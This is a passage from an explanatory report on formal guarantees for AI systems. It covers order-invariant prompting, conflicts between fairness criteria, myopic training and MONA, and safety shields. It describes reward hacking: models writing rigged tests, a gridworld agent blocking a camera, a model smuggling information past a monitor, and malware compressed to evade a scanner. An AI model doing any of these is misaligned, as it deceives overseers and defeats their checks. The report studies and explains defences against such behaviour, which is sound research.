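Reordering a list is an easier symmetry to define because it requires no vocabulary. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes weighted sums over the tokens in the text. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so order enters the calculation through the position codes and the *attention mask*, a table of which tokens may contribute to which. In most language models each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so each applicant's description draws on the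 descriptions listed before it but not on those listed after it.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which blocks both routes for a chosen part of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Hire: Ana nurse Ben clerk Answer:" and each word is one token.

| | Hire: | Ana | nurse | Ben | clerk | Answer: |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
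| Usual position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both applicants' descriptions now start at position 2. The new mask lets "clerk" draw on "Hire:" and "Ben" but not on "Ana" or "nurse", while "Answer:" still draws on everything. Swapping the applicants changes none of the sums, so the output stays the same whatever the model's weights. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues made only one of the two changes, some variation between orders remained, and the mask usually mattered more than the positions.

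The method needs no retraining, but it gives the model input unlike anything it was trained on. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on eight models with multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every model except the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 scored within the range of its results on two ordinary orderings. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they compared the method with all 24 orderings of the four options for some of the models. The Llama 2 models scored about as well as they did with a typical ordering, or better, but Llama 3 scored as badly as it did with its worst ordering.

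They also found that labels can undo the guarantee. Numbering the options improved accuracy, probably because the models had trained on numbered questions, but it also gave the models the order of the options. An employer who labels the applicants "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" reintroduces the order that the architecture removed.

Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on MMLU questions in the order-free format. The usual objective, which only raises the probability of the right answer, made accuracy worse. An objective that also pushes the right answer ahead of the strongest wrong one by a fixed margin worked better. On CommonsenseQA, which they had not trained on, both finetuned models answered more questions correctly in the order-free format than the original models had answered correctly in at least one of two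 ordinary orders. General language ability hardly suffered, with the basic model's perplexity rising from 12.66 to 12.76.

Summaries, however, were clearly worse than with ordinary prompting when Brown and McIlroy split 20-sentence extracts from company reports into four blocks and presented the blocks as an unordered set. The fine-tuning did not help. In one example, the fine-tuned model wrote a one-sentence summary followed by a string of questions about the text. One likely reason the symmetry suits a set of applications better than a report is that a report's sentences depend on earlier ones, so removing their order removes some of their meaning.

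*Set-LLM* changes the mask more thoroughly. It lets each token in the prompt use information from tokens before and after it, but not from tokens in other items of the same set. Without this restriction, the model could not distinguish "Ana strong, Ben weak" from "Ana weak, Ben strong", because in both cases the names share one position and the adjectives share the next. The adapted models need fine-tuning. The table compares Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with and without the change, with both versions fine-tuned on each set of questions.

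| Questions | Before, average order | Before, worst order | Before, vote over orders | After, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 84.11% | 76.77% | 84.06% | 84.33% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.20% | 23.72% | 58.87% | 57.76% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.31% | 69.62% | 78.38% | 79.93% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 74.80% | 63.00% | 76.05% | 75.38% |

In the "worst order" column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. On the science questions, most of the ordinary model's correct answers depended on the order. The new architecture removed that dependence and slightly raised average accuracy on all four sets. Voting did better on two of them but needed up to 24 runs per question.

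The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and these differences build up over many layers. *Set-LLM* therefore uses 32-bit numbers when answering questions, and its tests found no inconsistencies at that precision, though each run is slower than it would be in the 16-bit format used for training. A guarantee for all weights still depends on the hardware and number format behaving as the proof assumes.

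### Whether symmetry still pays in large models

A larger model might learn to ignore order without a special architecture. The *Set-LLM* results on three Llama models partly support this. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between average and worst order was 10.3 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6.4 for the 3-billion model and 6.1 for the 8-billion model. The new architecture's advantage over the ordinary models' average also shrank, from 2.2 points to 1.4. But the largest model still had a 6-point gap, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so these results don't show how much order sensitivity remains in the leading models.

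Evidence from physics supports the same conclusion. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and interact. Ordinary networks could match the data efficiency of equivariant ones if they trained for long enough on rotated and shifted copies of the examples, but the equivariant networks did better at every compute budget tested.

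Average accuracy is only part of what matters morally, because training on reordered examples makes order effects rarer but doesn't rule them out for any particular applicant.

### Choosing which differences are irrelevant

None of these methods determines which symmetry to build in. Grupen and colleagues divide each agent's attributes into sensitive ones, which should not affect its reward, and others, such as speed, which may. This division is harmless for robots in a game, but whether an employer may pay slower workers less is a moral and legal question, particularly if a disability makes them slow. The designer has to answer that question before applying the mathematics.

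A designer can also impose too much symmetry. If exchanging two applicants' qualifications had to leave the verdict unchanged, the model could not take qualifications into account. A medical system that had to treat men and women identically would offer both the same screening for ovarian cancer. Swapping words can also have effects beyond the groups of people the designer meant to treat alike. *Equi-Tuning* includes gay/straight among its pairs, and its definition of fairness requires the two words to be equally likely after any neutral prompt, including "she drove", where "straight" would describe a route.

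Designers often simply delete the sensitive attribute from the input, an approach known as *fairness through unawareness*. This leaves in proxies, which are other inputs that carry the same information. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have had a career break. A model that isn't given the applicants' gender but rejects everyone who has had a break will accept 90% of the men and 60% of the women. It still passes the swap test, because changing the gender on a form doesn't change its decision.

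The designer could delete career breaks too, but first names, schools and hobbies may also indicate gender, and deleting every such clue could leave little to judge by. Word swaps can miss these clues too. If the list contains man/woman but no first names, the guarantee doesn't cover a prompt about Emily.

Unawareness can even make a model less fair. Suppose that in this firm's records, men usually had career breaks because they were dismissed and women because they were caring for children, and that only the dismissals predict poor work. A model given the applicant's gender could learn to disregard women's breaks. A model without that information has to give every break the same weight, so it lowers women's scores for breaks that reveal little about their work. Correcting this means either breaking the symmetry or collecting a better input, such as the reason for the break.

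### Ties and equally bad treatment

A deterministic symmetric rule cannot choose between two identical applicants. Suppose Ana and Ben submit identical applications for one job. The swap σ leaves the input x unchanged, so σx = x, and the equivariance of the rule f gives f(x) = f(σx) = σf(x). The output must therefore stay the same when its two places are swapped. "Hire the first" and "hire the second" both change under the swap, so the rule can only hire both or neither.

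The same thing happens in voting when one voter prefers option a and another prefers option b. Swapping both the voters' names and the options restores the original ballots. A rule that treats voters alike and options alike therefore can't pick a winner.

A lottery solves the problem, since each applicant's chance is 0.5 and stays the same if the two are swapped. Only the chances are equal, because one applicant still doesn't get the job. The designer has to add the lottery, because ordinary code for finding the highest score often returns the first of two equal ones, which makes the result depend on the order of the list again. *Set-LLM* breaks ties at random when it takes a vote over orders. In the pursuit game, the random starting positions act as a lottery that decides which of three identical agents gets the capture.

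Symmetry also doesn't guarantee that anyone is treated well. A model that rejects every applicant is equivariant. Grupen and colleagues tested a simple team in which each pursuer runs straight at the evader, and found that it was very fair but made very few captures. Below a speed of 0.9, the agents in their unconstrained team also rarely made captures and came to "share equitably in failure", so even that team scored well on fairness.

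Averaging a language model has a similar effect. In their 2023 follow-up, Basu and colleagues observe that if GPT-2 writes negatively about one group, averaging makes its text about the other group more negative too. Their remedy generates a few words at a time for each group, keeps the version a classifier rates most favourably, and uses it for both groups with the demographic terms swapped. The texts became more positive as well as equal, but the symmetry produces only the equality. The more positive tone comes from a learned classifier, of the same kind that had rated identical descriptions of gay and straight men differently.

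### When criteria of fairness conflict

So far, fairness has meant that a rule gives the same result when two people swap places. Other criteria compare results across groups, and these can conflict. Suppose a bank refuses loans to people it predicts will default. Group A and group B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B would default. In each group, the bank's test flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

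| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in total | 50 | 20 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The test is equally good at catching defaulters in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. Yet a good payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused as a good payer in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which examined a tool for predicting reoffending, that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of a group who would default, v the share of flagged people who would default, and t the share of defaulters whom the test catches, then the share of good payers wrongly flagged is

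p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same for two groups but p differs, the share wrongly flagged must also differ, unless every flag is correct or the test catches no defaulters. The bank could use different thresholds to equalise the rates of wrongful refusal, but then a flag would indicate a different chance of default in each group, or the test would miss a larger share of defaulters in one of them.

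Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They consider three fairness conditions: a given score means the same risk in every group, the average score of people who would default is the same in every group, and the average score of people who would not default is also the same in every group. All three can hold at once only if the groups have the same default rate or the scores predict perfectly.

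No architecture can get around these results, because they apply to any predictor. A designer can build in one of the criteria, but somebody has to decide whether wrongful refusals matter more than missed defaults or consistent scores. The fairness theorem for the pursuit game avoids this conflict because its first assumption is that the agents are identical in everything that affects performance, so they have no difference in underlying rates that would make the criteria conflict.

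## Myopic agents, which gain nothing from later steps

A mechanic might loosen a bolt today so that the customer has to come back next month. Researchers have proposed myopic training to keep AI systems from learning such plans, which do harm now to gain something later. It credits each action only with its immediate reward, so a system gets no reward in training for setting up a later success.

A monitor could block some such plans, but someone would have to foresee each trick and write a rule against it. Myopic training instead removes what the agent would gain from these plans, so nobody has to predict them.

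### How later rewards favour a bad first step

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Write r₁ for the reward at the present step, r₂ for the next one, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the end of the run. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only r₁. *Open Problems in Myopia*, co-written by Evan Hubinger, gives the example of a system that imitates a person. If its discount factor is 0, it will never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

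Suppose a programming assistant writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward if the program passes them. The assistant can write thorough tests, or rig them by making them so easy that almost any program passes.

| First step | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Rigged tests | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |

With γ at 1, ordinary training favours the rigged tests by 10.9 to 6, while myopic training favours the thorough ones by 1 to 0.9. The rigged tests earn more once γ exceeds 0.02, so even a nearly myopic agent may write them. The result also depends on the immediate rewards in the first column, since a fully myopic agent would write rigged tests if they earned 1.1 immediately.

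Myopia can also make an agent useless. When the bridge robot is on the north bank, stepping forward and waiting both earn −0.01 that turn, so a purely myopic robot has no reason to step forward.

### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this estimate as part of its immediate reward. The agent then maximises

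r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the ordinary reward for the present step and r_A is the overseer's approval. An overseer who approves of progress towards the south bank gives the robot a reason to start walking.

In the test-writing example, an overseer might give thorough tests an approval of 5 and rigged tests an approval of 2. The thorough tests then win by 6 to 2.9. But rigged tests would win if the overseer gave them an approval more than 0.1 higher than that of the thorough tests.

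In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways training can make an agent take account of the future. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards later, even in ways no person understands. Under MONA, the agent learns only what the overseer expected to be useful. It may still act faster than a person could, or propose a new strategy and explain why it would work.

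The approval can come from a person, a written rule, another model, a prediction market or a months-long research project, because the agent needs it only during training. The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over the later ones as well. The two differ because, although the action affects later states in both cases, no path in MONA's diagram leads from a later state to a reward that counts towards the present choice.

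The theorem assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states, since an arrow from a later state to the approval would restore the path. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

In this report's terms, MONA's guarantee holds at the optimum and covers only the agent's incentive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly optimised MONA agent might carry out a multi-step hack by accident, if its first step also happened to look best at the time. They think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks, because long plans that produce good-looking but harmful results are hard to find by chance.

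Two further theorems describe how well MONA can perform. If the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds an optimal policy for the whole task. If it equals what some expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert, whereas an agent that only imitated the expert could at best match them.

"Optimal" here means optimal under the reward the designer wrote down, including its faults. In the test-writing example, the best continuation earns 5 after thorough tests and 10 after rigged ones, so an overseer who gave these values as approvals would train a MONA agent to rig the tests. MONA is safer than ordinary training only when the overseer's forecast reflects what people want rather than the faulty reward.

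### Rigged tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried the test-writing task on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, using 649 short programming problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The model then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test-writing reward counted a tenth as much as the program reward. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the prompt called it a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it.

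The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model submitted a program that sorted the list.

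The ordinarily trained model earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA model's programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Both models tried rigged tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. MONA achieved this even though the rating of the tests did not detect the fault that the other model exploited.

Their gridworld, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 board can push two boxes into a hole in one corner, and a camera watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and the run ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first one too. This is *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a way the designer would not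 want.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that delivers one box as intended, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. An agent that optimised one step ahead, as MONA prescribes, didn't hack. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. When they made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more steps, the agent could optimise further ahead without hacking. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes would have to guess cautiously.

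A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

In another version, they trained neural networks on the gridworld. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
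|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had succeeded only because the agent never came across the hack, by starting MONA training from a network that always hacked. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed.

### Approval that depends on results

The gridworld approval came from an exact calculation of the intended behaviour, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with two simple learned classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to an intended run, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hacked run. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

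This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath's agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to hack it.

Letting the overseer check outcomes would make approval more accurate, but it can also bring the hacking back. In a third experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, on loan applications, MONA kept a model from smuggling forbidden information past a monitor. The smuggling returned when approval was calculated by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. Although the agent still had no reason to cooperate with its later self, it could now gain by influencing the frozen model.

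Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on results. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally. This rules out any strategy the overseer couldn't carry out. In a looser method, the overseer judges how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But if traders noticed that rigged tests would earn a high reward, they would bid up the forecast, and the overseer would approve the rigged tests without knowing why. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

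### Outer training loops

Developers often train many versions of a system and keep the ones that perform best. This selection is an outer layer of training, and it can reward foresight even when every version is myopic.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the previous one.

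| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so a myopic agent should always defect. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any action taken now to increase later reward, such as changing what a website's users like so that their clicks become easier to predict.

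Agents with a discount factor of 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. A steady cooperator earns 0 per step and a steady defector earns −0.5, so population-based training copies the cooperators, even though no agent receives credit for later rewards. The effect was stronger when replacements were more frequent.

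Q-learning, a common learning method, failed even without an outer loop. It estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often at the previous step, cooperating would average −0.5 and defecting 0. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so its estimates for the two actions can stay close together. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

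As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the game after every step, so that a different agent benefited from any cooperation. Cooperation fell nearly to the level of the agents without an outer loop, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. The remedy did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic. The outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

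A company that trains several myopic recommenders and keeps the one that earns the most over a month is running an outer training loop by hand, and this can favor recommenders whose actions raise later earnings. A developer checking whether a system is myopic therefore has to look at how the company chooses between versions as well as at the discount factor.

### Plans a model already has

Myopic training gives a model no reason to learn long plans, but it may not remove plans the model has already learned. A language model trained to predict one word at a time can still write a coherent page, because it has learned from text by people who planned what they wrote. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if developers have given a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage. In the blog post, they add that an agent might reason about its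 own goals and take a single action that commits its later selves to those goals, which may differ from the reward it was trained on.

It is encouraging that the network unlearned the camera hack, but that hack was easy to penalise because pushing a box in front of the camera delayed the delivery and so earned less approval than heading for the hole. If every step of a plan looks as good to the overseer as the honest alternative, training will not discourage the plan.

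### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies myopia to a whole conversation instead of a single action. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent maximises only the reward for the current episode. Those rewards are final by the time the operator can carry the agent's influence outside, so power in the outside world cannot increase them.

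The agent still plans within an episode. It could write rigged tests at the start to earn a higher mark at the end. If the operator asks for a solution, the agent earns reward for one that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct.

The agent's beliefs pose another difficulty, because it has to learn from experience how its rewards arise. It might hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. An agent that accepted the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with the right properties doesn't ensure that the agent in it behaves well. The same warning applies to the theorem about MONA.

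Cohen and colleagues' solution makes the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. They prove that from some episode onwards the agent plans with a hypothesis in which outside events can't affect its current rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

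The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is indirect, since it shows only that among successful agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. The paper also proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much as a human mentor, provided the true description of the world is among its hypotheses. Meeting that condition takes so many hypotheses that nobody could run the agent. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a 2021 version of the work, reaches the same results but gives only informal reasons for trusting the agent before it has learned enough.

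### Language models that do not prepare for later words

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much worse a model performs with a different kind of myopia. When a transformer predicts a token, it can use results it calculated at earlier tokens. Ordinary training therefore shapes the early calculations partly to help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence, so that training shaped the calculation at each token only to predict the next one.

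"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests two explanations for why a model's calculations at one token contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model does extra work now because it will be useful later. In *breadcrumbs*, the work needed for the next token also happens to help with later ones. Myopic training prevents only pre-caching, so the drop in performance it causes shows how much pre-caching matters.

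In an artificial task, the answer sometimes depended on a calculation for each of the ten previous numbers. A small network could hardly finish in time unless it had done these calculations in advance. Ordinary networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

Myopia reduced performance much less on real text. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 64-token passages and measured their prediction error (cross-entropy).

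| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. Perplexity, the measure used above for word swaps, rose from about 27 to 30. In a second set of experiments, Wu and colleagues retrained existing models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that myopia reduced performance more in larger models.

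Models have grown far beyond that, and later evidence is mixed on how much they prepare for later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the amount of preparation depends on the task. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the early calculations mostly concerned the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths through a network, those calculations also held information about much later steps. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's Gemma 2, where features that help with the next token contributed more to predicting later tokens than pre-cached features did.

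Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in three families of models. At the end of the first line, models in all three families already carried information about the coming rhyme, and larger models carried more of it. But only one model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, used this information to choose the rhyme. *LightMTP* (2026) finds that training a model to anticipate later tokens eventually makes it worse at predicting the next one. None of these experiments measures what a large model would lose under myopic training.

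Even if this training took little compute, it would not make a model myopic in MONA's sense. It limits what the network calculates in advance, but the model could still learn from later rewards to write rigged tests.

### What myopia costs

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of that move, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Giving up that move would have had no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a surprising strategy that earns a high reward may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

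MONA's overseer also has more work to do, because it has to judge an email when the agent sends it, while an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before deciding on a reward. A comment under the blog post describes an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu because the overseer wasn't paying attention. The overseer can then approve of going back, so the mistake makes the agent slower but not useless. The same comment suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would catch many simple errors.

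The overseer's foresight could bring back the danger that myopia was meant to remove. Suppose an agent picks berries, and the overseer approves of whatever should lead to more berries. If taking over the neighbours' land would do that, the agent learns to take land. One defence is that a human overseer who sees the agent taking land will disapprove, even if it would increase the harvest. This is plausible for actions people recognise, but less convincing when the actions are so unfamiliar that the overseer can judge them only by predicting their results.

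Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first. They suggested considering MONA where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all. In their example, an agent learns to make money by emailing malicious software, which a scanner catches. Ordinary training that penalises getting caught may teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to learn this unless compression looks useful to the overseer.

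Myopic agents can still gain from harm that is rewarded within a single step. A chatbot that flatters a user gets a good rating straight away, so myopic training rewards flattery as readily as ordinary training does. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This cheat fits into one step, so myopia did not remove the incentive for it, but the penalty for long programs did.

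The designer decides how much fits into one step. If an agent works for a day before anyone rates the result, and training treats that day as one step, the agent can plan and carry out a long deception within it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

Myopia also doesn't prevent harm that is a by-product of the agent's task. If the bridge robot's overseer forgets the person in the way and approves every step towards the south bank, the robot still knocks that person into the river.

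## Shields that block forbidden actions

A shield blocks a robot's forbidden actions, whatever the robot has learned. Working out which actions to block is hard, because an action that breaks no rule can lead to a position where every later action breaks one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a car driving towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, even though driving on would not yet break a rule.

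### How a program computes a shield

The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has five steps:

1. The designer writes the rule, which must be a safety property, as an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and stores only what the rule requires it to remember. If the run breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.
2. The designer supplies a model of the environment that lists what can follow each action. The model can leave out probabilities and anything that has no bearing on the rule, but it has to include every relevant outcome that could really occur.
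3. A program combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent, which picks the actions, and an imaginary opponent, which picks the worst outcomes the model permits.
4. The program crosses out every state in which the agent has broken the rule. It then crosses out every state in which each available action could lead to a crossed-out state, and repeats this until a round crosses out nothing new.
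5. From each state that remains, the agent can avoid a breach for ever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among these states.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five cells. Cells 1 and 2 are level, cells 3 and 4 form an icy ramp, and a person sits on cell 5 at the bottom. The robot must never enter cell 5. The table shows where each action could take the robot.

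| Robot on | Forward | Wait | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 4 | 4 | 2, or 4 if the wheels slip |
| Cell 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The program first crosses out cell 5, then cell 4, where every action leads to cell 5, and then cell 3, where every action could lead to cell 4. The next round crosses out nothing, because a robot on cell 2 can wait. Cells 1 and 2 remain, and the only action the shield blocks there is the step forward from cell 2. A shield that checked only one step ahead would let the robot onto the ramp and would have no safe action to allow if the robot reached cell 4. If the robot started on cell 3, no shield could guarantee the person's safety.

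The automaton adds little here because the rule depends only on the robot's position. It matters more for rules that depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. Whenever the tank's inlet valve opens or closes, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to count the seconds since the last change. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out at any time. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

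### Filtering options or correcting choices

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. On cell 2, the robot could choose only "wait" or "back". A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. If the robot chose "forward", the shield could replace it with "wait".

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of options. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training, but the designer has to choose what replaces a blocked action. The replacement might be a fixed action, such as braking, or the safe action that the agent rates most highly.

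Corrections also complicate learning. If the robot chooses "forward" and the shield makes it wait, the trainer can penalise "forward" or credit it with whatever reward waiting earned. Crediting it may leave "forward" in the robot's final policy, because choosing it has never led to a bad result. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that penalties don't guarantee its removal either. With both methods, the shield has to stay in place after training because the robot may not have learned to avoid the person.

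### The classical guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two things about their shields. The first is safety, meaning that the shielded agent never breaks the rule, whatever policy it follows. This holds because the agent starts in a state that the program has not crossed out, every such state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another such state.

The second is minimal interference, also known as maximal permissiveness, which means that the shield never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe. The shield blocks an action only if the model permits some outcome from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a breach, so a policy that takes this action is not safe in every environment that fits the model.

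This guarantee depends on the model, and it covers the agent's mistakes during training as well as its later behaviour. What counts as "minimal" also depends on the model. If the designer listed slipping as possible, the shield blocks the agent from using the ramp even when the ramp is dry.

In one of the original experiments, a robot on a 9×9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds on a desktop computer. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

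The water-tank controller likewise found its best policy much sooner with a shield. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out left the score about the same. In all four kinds of task, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. But in the grid and driving tasks, breaking the rule also reduced the agent's reward, so the shield mostly prevented mistakes that the agent would have learned to avoid anyway. A task in which the forbidden action earns a high reward is a harder test of a shield.

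### Rules that tolerate a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a breach, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, this may leave the agent with almost no allowed actions, so researchers also study rules that limit the probability of a breach.

The backward iteration then calculates a number for each state instead of crossing states out. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a breach that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s already breaks the rule. Otherwise,

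V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

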